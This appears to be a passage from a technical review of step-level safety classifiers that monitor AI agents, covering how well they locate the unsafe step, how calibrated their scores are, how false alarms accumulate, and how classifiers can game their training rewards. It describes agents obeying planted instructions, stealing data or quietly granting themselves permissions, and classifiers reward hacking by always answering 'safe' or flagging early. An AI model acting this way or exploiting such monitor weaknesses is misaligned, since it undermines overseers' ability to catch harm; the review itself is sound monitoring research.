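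| Training | Two or more steps early | One step early | At the last preventable step | Late or never | Mean distance from the boundary | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 22.8% | 30.0% | 26.9% | 20.2% | 2.10 | 79.1% |
| With notes on violations | 21.5% | 28.8% | 29.3% | 20.4% | 2.02 | 77.1% |
| With both kinds of notes | 19.5% | 29.4% | 29.7% | 21.3% | 1.94 | 80.0% |

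The middle row is better evidence than the last row that detailed step supervision helps the classifier find the unsafe step. With notes on violations alone, the classifier flagged more safe runs than before, but in unsafe runs it raised fewer early alarms and more at the last preventable step. No single shift of the threshold produces both changes. Most of the gain at the last preventable step (2.4 of 2.8 points) had already appeared at this stage. In the last row, both the late share and the pass rate rose, which could partly be because the classifier became more reluctant to intervene, since that would also move its alarms later.

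The effect is small, though. The 2.8 points amount to about 35 runs if the test used the same 1,260 unsafe runs as the main timing comparison. Gu and colleagues report how much J varies between training seeds, but not how much the timing varies.

A mean distance of 1.94 steps is also less precise than it sounds, because the benchmark runs are short. If the last preventable step is step 3, a classifier that always stops at step 1 is off by only two steps. The measure also treats the last preventable step as the ideal place to intervene, but StepSafe's reward gives full marks for asking about the address lookup at step 5, which the table counts as one step early. Gu and colleagues allow for this by calling an intervention timely if it comes at the last preventable step or one step before. By that definition, the timely share rose from 56.9% to 59.1%.

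### Earlier warnings from step labels

DreamGuard offers a larger effect, on a different skill. It is a small recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the agent's run and predicts how each proposed action would change it. After this pretraining, a further stage teaches it from step labels, including the targets that rise in the three steps before a hazard. The researchers removed each stage in turn and tested the results on ASSE-Security, a benchmark that played no part in the training:

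| Version | Unsafe runs flagged before the hazard | Safe runs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamGuard | 34.8% | 9.8% | 25.0 |
| Without the training on step labels | 9.8% | 2.4% | 7.4 |
| Without the pretraining | 63.0% | 92.0% | −29.0 |

The bottom row shows the step-1 problem in a real experiment. The version without pretraining has by far the best earliness score, but it also flags almost every safe run.

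The last column subtracts the false-alarm rate as a rough correction. This probably overcorrects, because a safe run can trigger an alarm at any step, while an unsafe run can do so only at the steps before the hazard. Even so, training on step labels raised the corrected figure from 7.4 to 25.0, and overall J from 61.7 to 67.4. The step labels therefore seem to have improved the network's ability to detect approaching hazards, as well as making it more likely to raise an alarm.

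On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard intervened before the hazard in 96.3% of unsafe runs, by an average of 3.63 steps, and flagged 3.7% of safe runs. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, which would make 96.3% equal to 26 of 27. The timing scores of several other systems, such as 87.1% for TRACES, don't fit 27 runs but do fit 31, so the systems may not all have been given exactly the same test.

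The average head start on ASSE-Security was only 0.61 steps, and hazards there tend to be immediate, which leaves little to anticipate. DreamGuard flagged 77.2% of the unsafe runs at some point. In 42.4% of the unsafe runs, the first alarm came at the hazard step or later. The measure doesn't separate alarms that came just in time from those that came too late.

TRACES, which learns from episode labels, flagged more of the unsafe ASSE-Security runs before the hazard than DreamGuard did (48.4%), but it also flagged 36.1% of the safe ones. The difference, 12.3 points, is about half of DreamGuard's. Both systems trained on the same runs, which makes this one of the closer comparisons between the two kinds of label. But their designs have little else in common, so the labels may not explain the gap.

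### Trained on whole runs, tested on steps

Comparisons between finished systems are weaker evidence, because the systems differ in their data, base models and prompts as well as their labels. One result is still striking. Zheng and colleagues tested AgentDoG, which learned from episode labels, alongside the general model of the same size and family:

| Classifier | Training labels | Accuracy on whole runs | Accuracy on single steps |
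|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None for safety | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| AgentDoG | Episodes | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| TS-Guard | Steps | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| StepGuard | Steps and episodes | 83.0% | 84.8% |

AgentDoG's safety training went with a gain of 3.6 points on whole runs and a loss of 26.8 points on single steps.

The reported scores also show that it mostly erred by flagging safe steps as unsafe. On the test set built from AgentDojo, an accuracy of 53.7% and an F1 of 55.6 imply that it caught nearly every unsafe step but flagged about 65% of the safe ones. On TS-Bench-Harm, the safe steps it correctly passed made up only about 2.5% of all steps in the test. Gu and colleagues saw the same tendency in their own tests, where AgentDoG missed 8.2% of unsafe runs but passed only 41.3% of safe ones.

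A classifier can place its first alarm on the right step only if it has not flagged any earlier step, so false alarms at this rate make localization almost impossible. If a classifier flags 65% of safe steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it raises no alarm in the first five steps of the mail run is 0.35⁵, or 0.5%. StepGuard flagged about 6% of the safe steps in the AgentDojo set, which under the same assumption gives a chance of 0.94⁵, or 73%.

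AgentDoG's poor results on individual steps may have causes other than its episode labels. It caught the unsafe steps but misclassified safe ones, so a stricter alarm threshold, which the comparison doesn't include, might recover some of the lost performance. AgentDoG was also trained only on finished runs, whereas TRACES gave useful early warnings after training on episode labels with a loss designed for prefixes. The result is a good reason not to deploy an auditor of finished runs as a monitor, but a poor basis for choosing between episode and step labels.

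TS-Guard's advantage on single steps should be discounted because it was trained on part of the same benchmark. Some of StepGuard's lead surely comes from StepGen's matched runs, regardless of how they were labeled.

### Learning to spot the decisive error

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to train a model to locate the step at fault, and it deals with task failures. It trains an auditor that monitors a team of AI agents and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm, naming the step and the agent at fault. The auditor is meant to find the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have let a failed run succeed.

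The training set has about 2,300 runs from mathematics, coding and general agent tasks. The team created some of the failures by inserting a fault into a successful run and letting the agents continue. If the agents recovered, the team discarded the run, so every remaining fault had a known position and a real effect. For natural failures, language models proposed a decisive step, and a majority of separate checks had to confirm that the error was real, substantial, decisive and the earliest.

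When the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on this set with reinforcement learning alone, it learned to answer "safe" at every step, because rewards for naming the exact step came too rarely to teach it anything else. They therefore started with pairs of prompts that differ by a single turn. One prompt ends just before the decisive error, and the right answer is "continue". The other includes the error, and the right answer is "alarm". They then used GRPO, with a reward for the form of the verdict, its timing and the agent it blamed.

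The resulting auditor beat the best proprietary model in the test by up to 19.9% in exact-step F1, with about a third of the localization error. The comparison models included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Zhang and colleagues also tested the auditor on Who&When, an outside benchmark of failed runs.

This is good evidence that a small model can learn to locate errors from step labels. It doesn't show that a model trained on the same runs with episode labels would have done worse. The auditor also had many training examples of this definition of a decisive error, and the proprietary models had none. The failed attempt with reinforcement learning alone may be more useful to developers, because it shows that accurate step labels and a step reward can still produce a classifier that never flags an error.

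The definition needs changes to apply to safety. The mail assistant returns a good invoice summary, so its run contains no decisive error by the usual test of task success.

### A prompted judge can be well timed

Some of the best timing figures come from a model with no training on step labels at all. Felicia and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a structured safety prompt and showed it each run one step at a time. They compared it with a set of 847 pattern-matching rules for suspicious code, on 108 rogue and 108 clean runs:

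| Detector | Recall | Safe runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Rogue runs with a timely alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| Alarm at a random step of every run | 100% | 100% | 0.24 | 24% |

The pattern-matching rules caught most rogue runs, but their timing was no better than chance. On average, they flagged a run five steps before the violation, because the patterns also match ordinary code. Judged by recall alone, the rules would have looked fairly close to the language model.

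GPT-4.1-mini's rate was also close to the paper's figure of 0.92 for people. But these were generated runs with one deliberate violation each, and some kinds of violation are easy to spot. The model's early intervention rate was 1.00 for destructive actions and for attacks on the software supply chain, but 0.78 for data theft and 0.72 for agents that quietly gave themselves extra permissions. These figures are rough because each category had only about 18 rogue runs. The rate is also higher because alarms count if they come up to three steps after the violation. In the mail run, that rule would count an alarm that came too late.

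### Longer runs and subtler faults

Finding the unsafe step is much harder when the agent makes a mistake without being attacked, such as reporting a hotel's address after the lookup returned nothing. Wang and colleagues tested this on HINTBench, whose runs average 24 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 at judging whether a run was risky, but its F1 for finding the risky steps was 59.4.

Even that score overstates how well the model finds the unsafe step, because the three-step tolerance covers up to seven steps of a 24-step run and most risky runs contain more than one risky step. In the mail run, any alarm from step 3 onward would count as correct. When the model also had to identify which of twelve types of fault had occurred, its score dropped to 36.1. The best score in the main comparison was 36.7, and people scored 73.2 on the same task.

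On HINTBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59.9 for finding risky steps with no reasoning budget and 60.1 with the largest, so more reasoning barely helped. The study couldn't test its safety classifiers on this task because their standard output doesn't include a step number. HINTBench therefore shows how much room there is for improvement, but it doesn't test whether step-level training helps.

AgentProcessBench shows a similar gap, though its scoring allows no tolerance. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models on it. The best, a Gemini 3 Flash preview with reasoning turned on, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs. In the mail run, a judge that wrongly marks the address lookup gets five of six labels right but the first error wrong.

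Step accuracy may be close to its ceiling on this benchmark, because a separate group of people who relabeled 100 runs without seeing any model's suggestions agreed with the official labels on 84.1% of steps. That check gives no agreement figure for the first error, so it is unclear how much of the remaining third comes from model mistakes and how much from real ambiguity.

First-error accuracy is also flawed, because it counts a run without errors as correct if the judge reports none. Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters labeled only 35.3% of steps correctly but scored 37.5% on first errors, presumably in part because clean runs raised its score. ProcessBench avoids this problem by measuring accuracy separately on faulty and correct solutions, then combining the two.

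Fan and colleagues also trained a model on 800 of the runs with GRPO, using step accuracy as the reward. Its step accuracy on the other 200 runs rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. The gain is large, but training optimized step accuracy directly, and the researchers don't report whether the model got better at finding the first error. The 1,000 runs also come from only 200 tasks, with five runs per task, so unless the split kept all runs of a task together, the model had already seen many of the test tasks in training.

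### Whose boundary the test uses

A classifier scores better on localization if it learned the same rule as the test for where unsafe behavior begins. When a lookup precedes an email, careful annotators disagree on which is the first unsafe step. Suppose 30% of unsafe runs contain a preparatory step like that lookup just before the violation. A classifier that learned to flag such steps could prevent every harm and still lose 30 percentage points of exact-match accuracy on a test that marks the later step.

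On the 1,260 unsafe runs, the larger StepSafe first intervened exactly at the last preventable step in 29.3%. The next best open classifier, SafePred, which predicts an action's consequences before the action runs, did so in 22.1%. But the same model wrote the landmarks for StepSafe's training and for the test, so StepSafe, unlike SafePred, had a chance to learn that model's habits. Its seven-point lead could come from better timing, from learning those habits, or from both.

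The experiments within StepSafe are fairer because every version learned from the same labeler. But self-distillation gives the teacher the annotations, so the student may move closer to the labeler's habits as well as to the true boundary. The DreamGuard result on ASSE-Security may have the same problem, because one team prepared the step labels for both the training benchmark and the test.

A more direct comparison comes from mathematics, where Gan and colleagues' classifier found the first error much more often when trained on step labels than on final answers. An equivalent test for safety would train two copies of one model on the same runs, one with step labels and the other with episode labels and a loss suited to prefixes. Both copies would need thresholds that flag the same share of safe runs, say 5%, and people who had seen neither copy's training labels would mark where runs become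 unsafe. None of the safety studies above combines these controls. StepGuard's experiment with labels on prefixes comes closest. It kept the model and the number of examples fixed but scored only verdicts on whole runs.

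## Are step-level scores better calibrated?

A classifier can stop the right step and still give it a misleading probability. This matters to an operator who uses the scores to decide which steps to block and which to send to a person.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a classifier scores ten actions. It gives five of them a 0.1 probability of being unsafe, and one of those five is unsafe. It gives the other five 0.9, and three of them are unsafe. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions with similar probabilities into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share that were unsafe, and weights each gap by the bin's share of all predictions:

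ECE = 0.5 × |0.1 − 0.2| + 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.20

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Seven of the predictions are off by 0.1 and three by 0.9, so

Brier = (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25

Lower is better on both measures. Other scores for the same ten actions would give these results:

| Scores | ECE | Brier |
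|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for the first five, 0.9 for the others | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 for the first five, 0.6 for the others | 0 | 0.20 |

The classifier in the middle row has a perfect ECE because four of the ten actions are unsafe, but its scores don't show which ones an operator should block. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) warns about this flaw in measures that use bins. The last row has a better Brier score because that measure also rewards distinguishing safe actions from unsafe ones.

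ECE can also be low despite large errors on rare unsafe steps. Suppose a classifier correctly scores 970 of 1,000 steps near zero and gives the other 30 a score of 0.9, but only 15 of those are unsafe. Its ECE is only 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.012, even though half the steps it flags are safe. Average calibration error (ACE) is 0.20 because it weights the two bins equally.

Researchers also use "calibration" for two things that don't concern probabilities. Zheng and colleagues use it to mean bringing StepGuard's accuracy on safe and unsafe examples closer together. A classifier that is right on 80% of each class and reports 99% confidence every time would be calibrated in this sense but badly overconfident. Other researchers calibrate a threshold by choosing a cutoff that keeps false alarms below a target rate. This works even if the scores aren't probabilities, since halving every score and the cutoff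 would leave the alarms unchanged.

### Unsafe now, or unsafe in the end

A step score can judge the step itself, as StepGuard's does, or forecast how the whole episode will end, as Li and colleagues' TRACES score does. If 30% of the episodes that reach step 4 of the mail run later leak the records, a score of 0.30 at that step is correct as a forecast but far too high as a judgment of the step itself, which is opening the document. A calibration figure therefore means little unless the developer states which event the score refers to.

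The forecast, like a Monte Carlo label, depends on the agent, but Park and colleagues point out that process reward models receive no information about which model will continue the solution. If the company replaces its assistant with one that obeys planted instructions only 5% of the time, the forecast of 0.30 becomes six times too high. The probability that emailing the records breaks the policy stays the same, which is an advantage of step judgments for anyone who expects to change agents.

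A classifier's score can reflect the context as well as the content being judged. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked Llama Guard 3 to judge responses that contained only a space. On average, it gave these responses a 63% chance of being safe after harmless requests and 16% after harmful ones, though they were harmless in both cases. A step classifier could similarly give a harmless action a higher harm score because something earlier in the episode looked suspicious.

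### How false alarms add up

If errors are independent across steps, a classifier with the 1% per-step false-alarm rate used earlier would flag 39.5% of safe 50-step episodes. To flag only 1% of those episodes, it would need a per-step rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/50), or about 0.02% (one safe step in 5,000).

Real errors tend to cluster, however. Without assuming independence, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives only limits on the episode rate. With a per-step rate of p and n steps, it lies between p and n × p. For 50 steps at 1%, that is between 1% and 50%. Suppose 2% of safe episodes use an unusual but legitimate tool, and the classifier flags half the steps in those episodes and none elsewhere. The per-step rate is still 1%, but only 2% of episodes trigger an alarm.

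Testing more individual steps can't narrow this range. Developers need to set the cutoff using whole safe episodes, by recording the highest step score in each and choosing a value that few of those scores exceed. The episodes also need to be as long as those in deployment. If errors are independent across steps, a cutoff that flags 1% of safe six-step episodes flags 8% of safe 50-step ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes that took a weighted average over tokens raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

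Good average calibration doesn't prevent the problem either. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, which screens responses to prompts that may include images and has an ECE of only 4.3%. When it checked responses after every sentence with a cutoff of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of the harmless ones. It would have wrongly flagged some of these even if it had checked only the finished responses, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of repeated checks.

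A stronger kind of calibration would limit the accumulation. Suppose 1% of episodes are unsafe and, at every step, the forecast is correct given everything in the prefix. If the operator stops an episode when its forecast first reaches 0.5, at least half of the stopped episodes would have ended up unsafe. Since only 1% of episodes are unsafe, the operator can stop at most 2% of all episodes, however long they run. The same limit applies to step scores for the boundary step, since an episode has at most one. With a cutoff of 0.05, which an operator might choose if the harm were severe, the limit rises to 20%. ECE doesn't test for this kind of calibration, because it averages over steps with very different histories.

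### What the calibration studies found

The most detailed measurements of step scores come from mathematics. Park and colleagues had six language models write solutions, then continued each partial solution many times to estimate its real chance of success. They compared these estimates with scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model. They then retrained the reward model's last layer with quantile regression, which predicts several values for the chance of success, such as one that the true chance should fall below only 10% of the time. The table shows four of the twelve combinations of language model and benchmark, and uses the median prediction for the retrained model. MATH500 resembles the data used for retraining, and AIME is a much harder competition.

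| Problems and solver | ECE before | ECE after | ACE before | ACE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.279 | 0.184 |
| MATH500, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| AIME, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.284 | 0.078 | 0.458 | 0.399 |
| AIME, R1-Qwen-7B | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.368 | 0.126 |

The scores were mostly too optimistic, especially for weak solvers and hard problems. This may be partly because the reward model learned to judge whether steps are correct, while the test used its scores as forecasts of the final result. A weak solver can write three correct steps and still fail on the fourth. However, the Math-Shepherd reward model, which learned from the results of continuations, was also too optimistic.

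Retraining improved ECE in every case, but ACE much less consistently. Llama-3.1-8B solves under 3% of the AIME problems, so a reward model can get a low ECE there by nearly always predicting failure. Its rarer predictions that gave success a higher probability remained far off. A safety classifier could similarly get a low ECE by nearly always predicting "safe", even if the rare "unsafe" predictions that matter were poorly calibrated. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) improved on quantile regression with a method that guarantees correctly ordered quantiles, but the improvement appeared only in reward models that already ranked solutions reliably.

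Safety classifiers that judge whole prompts or responses also tend to be overconfident. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on twelve datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge). Most of the classifiers they examined closely made the majority of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. On jailbreak attempts, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for responses from Qwen and 37.3% for those from Koala. An operator who has checked a classifier's calibration on one agent's output therefore has little reason to trust it on another's.

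Newer work reports lower calibration errors, though on other datasets. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard, a classifier that judges a text by how well the text fits a model of safe or unsafe content. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard classified well in the same tests, but their confidence was less reliable. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained classifiers to give paraphrases the same verdict, which cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40%. The 8-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of about 23%.

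None of these studies, nor any of the step-level safety studies discussed earlier, compares a safety classifier trained on step labels with an otherwise identical one trained on episode labels. Such a comparison may exist elsewhere, but for now the claim that step labels improve calibration in safety classifiers rests on argument.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, though it is indirect. The paper set alarm thresholds for two classifiers that read unfinished text. The Streaming Content Monitor, trained on token labels, caught nearly all harmful responses in FineHarm, while Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations in a set of attacks collected by Anthropic. These results are hard to compare because the datasets differ and the Streaming Content Monitor had trained on FineHarm's training set. The experiment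 also measured detection at a given false-alarm rate, which would be weak evidence about calibration even if the datasets matched.

### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

Rewarding correct verdicts can push probabilities to extremes even when training works perfectly. Suppose 30% of the actions in a group of similar ones are unsafe. Supervised training on their labels teaches a classifier to give the word "unsafe" a probability of 0.3. If reinforcement learning instead gives 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, a classifier that answers "unsafe" 30% of the time earns 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 points on average, while one that always answers "safe" earns 0.70. Training therefore pushes the probability of "unsafe" toward zero, although the risk is still 30%. The penalty for drifting from the reference model limits this shift but doesn't reverse it.

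GRPO can add a second distortion when the model states a probability and the reward depends on it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict yes-or-no outcomes and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. On simulated data, ECE was 0.24 with ordinary GRPO and 0.002 without the division by the group's standard deviation. On data from gene experiments, the figures were 0.29 and 0.04. Accuracy was nearly the same either way, so it would not have revealed the problem.

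An example with two answers shows how the division causes this. Suppose the true chance that an action is unsafe is 70%, and the answers are 0.7 and 0.9. The 0.9 answer scores 0.25 better if the action is unsafe and 1.10 worse if it is safe, so its average difference is 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 = −0.15. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the better-scoring answer an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whatever the size of the gap. The average advantage of the 0.9 answer is then 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training reinforces the overconfident answer.

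StepGuard's training includes this division, but StepSafe's doesn't. Both systems reward verdicts instead of stated probabilities, so the first distortion could affect either one, and StepSafe's scores aren't necessarily better calibrated.

Writing out reasoning before the verdict also makes scores more extreme. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tested a Llama model fine-tuned for safety, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy, but with the cutoff set to allow 1% false alarms, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. In one example, the probability that an untuned model gave to a harmless message being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. When a model is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct verdicts, no cutoff can separate them. A monitor of 50-step episodes may need to average just one false alarm per 5,000 safe steps, which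 would be harder still.

Na found a similar pattern in a reasoning classifier trained partly by reinforcement learning. 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. ResponseGuard doesn't reason and had smoother scores, but the two classifiers also differ in base model and training objective.

Extreme scores also make it difficult to pass doubtful cases to a person or a larger model, because a classifier that gives nearly every case a 0 or a 1 has almost no middling scores to identify them by. Setting aside the half of cases where ResponseGuard was least confident cut its error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. Kramár and colleagues sent prompts with middling probe scores, about 8% of the total, to a larger model. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the larger model alone, although the uncertainty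 was large.

Developers can reward calibration directly. If the reward is one minus the squared error, as in the Brier score, a model gets the highest average reward by reporting 0.3 when the chance is 30%. But *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that giving this reward more weight improves calibration but lowers accuracy. Its method instead rewards a model for being more confident in partial solutions that are more likely to succeed. This improves how the scores rank solutions, but a score of 0.3 may still not mean a 30% chance. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) gives answers more weight in training when confidence and outcome disagree, and reports the best accuracy and calibration among the methods it compared. Both papers study reasoning models, so their results may not carry over to safety verdicts.

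### Repairs for long episodes

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T, chosen on held-out data. With T = 2, a logit of 4 becomes 2, and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Liu and colleagues chose T on one dataset and applied it to the others. Llama Guard's average ECE on responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, but MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Temperature scaling doesn't stop false alarms from accumulating over long episodes. It keeps the scores in the same order and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so a monitor with a cutoff of 0.5 would still flag 39.5% of safe 50-step episodes in the earlier example. Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling and two other standard corrections typically failed on AIME, because they adjust all scores by the same rule. Quantile regression did better because it could use the content and position of each step.

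Isotonic regression, one of the standard corrections, fits a non-decreasing curve that maps scores to observed frequencies. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) used it in *E-valuator* to correct the step scores of agents and reasoning models, then stopped a run whenever its predicted chance of success fell below a cutoff. The false-alarm rate still exceeded the target. Even correct probabilities would not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate here, because that rate also depends on how common failures are.

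Calibrating the running maximum, the highest score so far in an episode, addresses the problem more directly. The maximum can't fall, so it overstates the risk once the assistant has read a planted instruction and ignored it. To convert it to a probability, a developer has to measure how often episodes with a given maximum end badly, preferably at several episode lengths, since a long episode has more chances to reach a high score by accident.

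To control false alarms, the developer needs only a cutoff for an episode's highest step score. If the cutoff is the highest score seen in m safe episodes, the chance that more than a share α of new safe episodes will exceed it is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. Being 95% sure of a false-alarm rate below 5% therefore takes at least 59 safe episodes, and a rate below 1% takes 299. Gao had only 23 independent safe cases in one experiment, too few to be 95% sure of a rate below even 10%, so the monitor in that experiment had no threshold.

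Conformal thresholds, which Schirmer and colleagues tested, are a close relative. If a cutoff flags k of n safe calibration episodes, the simplest version accepts it when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

For a target false-alarm rate of 1%, 99 safe episodes are enough if the cutoff flags none of them. But this guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still give a higher rate. Both approaches count a flagged safe episode as one false alarm however many steps it contains, so they already account for the chance of a false alarm growing with the number of steps.

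Neither guarantee holds separately for each episode length. If most calibration episodes are short, the average rate can meet the target while the rate for long episodes exceeds it. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a single cutoff ignores how scores change with position, and suggest a separate cutoff for each step.

The guarantees also hold only if new safe episodes resemble the calibration ones, and they don't ensure that the monitor catches any unsafe episodes. Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo that ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time. At a cutoff meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. With two other monitors, cutoffs meant to allow 10% false alarms led to rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao counted ten attempts at the same task as one unit, which is harsher than judging a single run, and the test had slightly fewer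 unsafe cases than the minimum set in advance.

Sequential tests combine evidence across steps instead of waiting for one high score. At each step, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues estimates

M = (probability of these scores in a failing run) / (probability of these scores in a successful run)

If the estimate were exact, at most a fraction α of successful runs would ever have M reach 1/α, regardless of their length. For a false-alarm target of 1%, the alarm would be raised at M = 100. Because the estimate isn't exact, the team records the highest M in each of a set of successful calibration runs and uses those values to set the cutoff.

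On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require looking up several facts, the team compared methods at a target false-alarm rate of 40%. The sequential test caught 78% of failing runs with 31% false alarms. A cutoff on the raw scores, chosen from the maximum in each successful run, caught 36% with 12% false alarms. Uncorrected scores caught 84% with 60% false alarms. These false-alarm rates are far too high for a safety monitor. The study also covered only mathematics and question answering.

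Schirmer and colleagues found less benefit from sequential tests than Sadhuka and colleagues, who had reported earlier detection with them. On mathematics, simple cutoffs caught incorrect solutions earlier, about halfway through, but sequential tests tended to catch more of them. For one model, one version of the sequential test also exceeded its false-alarm target at the two strictest levels. The two studies used different scores, and Schirmer and colleagues averaged detection times only over the solutions each method caught, which makes a method look slower if it also catches difficult cases late.

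A sequential test can be worse than a cutoff at catching sudden harm. Suppose high scores occur at 20% of steps in unsafe runs and 2% in safe ones, and the test treats steps as independent. Each high score multiplies M by 10, and each ordinary score multiplies it by 0.8/0.98, or 0.82. After five ordinary steps in the mail run, M has fallen to 0.36, so the email would have to multiply M by about 276 to bring it to 100. A test designed for sudden changes would have less of this problem, but this simple one works better for an agent that drifts gradually into trouble than for one that leaks the records in a single action.

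*Learn then Bet* (2026) trains the monitor to produce scores suited to controlling false alarms and catching failures. It proves limits on both kinds of error while using the same runs for training and calibration, which would help developers who have few recorded runs.

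## Can the classifier cheat on its own training reward?

No threshold can rescue a classifier whose scores have little to do with harm, and reinforcement learning can produce one. Training makes high-scoring verdicts more probable whatever earned the score, so it reinforces a shortcut as readily as real detection. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it doesn't require any intent. Five shortcuts matter most for safety classifiers:

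| Shortcut | Sign | Test that exposes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the common verdict | High accuracy, few or no catches | Youden's J, which falls to zero | Observed |
| Flagging early to collect a timeliness bonus | Alarms bunch at the first steps | The same opening steps with a safe ending | Over-flagging observed, but a bonus as its cause only predicted |
| Hedging with "ask" | Many questions, few stops | A count of every question in safe runs | Predicted |
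| Relying on a surface cue, such as the tool's name | Errors cluster by tool or topic | The same tool with a different recipient or permission | Observed |
| Right verdict for a wrong reason | Explanations are vague or contradict the verdict | A comparison with a person's reasons | Observed, mostly outside safety |

### Always continuing

Suppose there are four episodes of 20 steps each. Three are safe, and the fourth has two steps that need an intervention. The classifier earns +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. If it always lets the episode continue, it is right on 78 of the 80 steps, so its average reward is (78 − 2)/80 = 0.95, even though it never catches anything. If the two kinds of step are instead given equal total weight, its average of +1 on the safe steps and −1 on the other two gives an overall reward of zero.

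| Classifier | Right verdicts | Average reward, steps weighted equally | Average reward, classes weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continues | 78 of 80 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Always stops | 2 of 80 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Catches both unsafe steps, with three false alarms | 77 of 80 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

When every step has equal weight, the useless classifier scores higher than the one that catches both unsafe steps. Even a perfect detector would score only 0.05 higher than the useless classifier.

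The weights also change how sure a classifier should be before it stops the agent. With equal step weights, stopping has a higher expected reward than continuing only if the chance that the step needs an intervention is above 50%. With equal class weights, each of the two unsafe steps counts 39 times as much as a safe one, so the threshold falls to 1/40, or 2.5%. That removes the reward advantage of always continuing, but it also makes the penalty for each false alarm small, and false alarms add up over long runs.

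In training, AgentForesight's auditor learned to answer "safe" at every step. StepSafe's supervised training on all steps moved its classifier partway toward the same behavior. Equal weights may not correct a classifier that already answers "safe" every time, because GRPO provides no learning signal when all the answers in a group are identical.

*TAP* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents. Its agents could act on a request directly or check first, and acting directly caused harm in about 10% of episodes. On the paper's three benchmarks, harmful episodes carried only 10%, 2% and 4% of the weight in the training objective. As GRPO training went on, the agents checked less and became less safe.

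The collapse isn't inevitable. *RH-Detect* (2026) trained a detector with GRPO to state the probability, from 0 to 100, that a model had gamed its task. Over 588 updates, the average reward stayed at about 0.7 to 0.8, with no steady drift toward an extreme answer. The reward depended on the stated probability, so a doubtful verdict and a confident one could earn different rewards, which isn't possible with a plain right-or-wrong reward.

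Youden's J is the simplest test for this shortcut, and Gu and colleagues point out that it is also zero for a classifier that flags at random. A classifier that flags 30% of runs at random has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.3 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.

### Shortcuts that equal weights don't remove

A bonus for early alarms pushes a classifier toward flagging everything. Suppose that three-quarters of the training episodes are unsafe and that each violation occurs at step 11. Handling an episode correctly earns 1 point, a false alarm on a safe episode loses 1, and each step of advance warning adds 0.1. A classifier that stops every unsafe episode at step 11 and passes every safe one averages 1 point. A classifier that stops every episode at step 1 earns 2 points on each unsafe episode and loses 1 on each safe one, for an average of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25.

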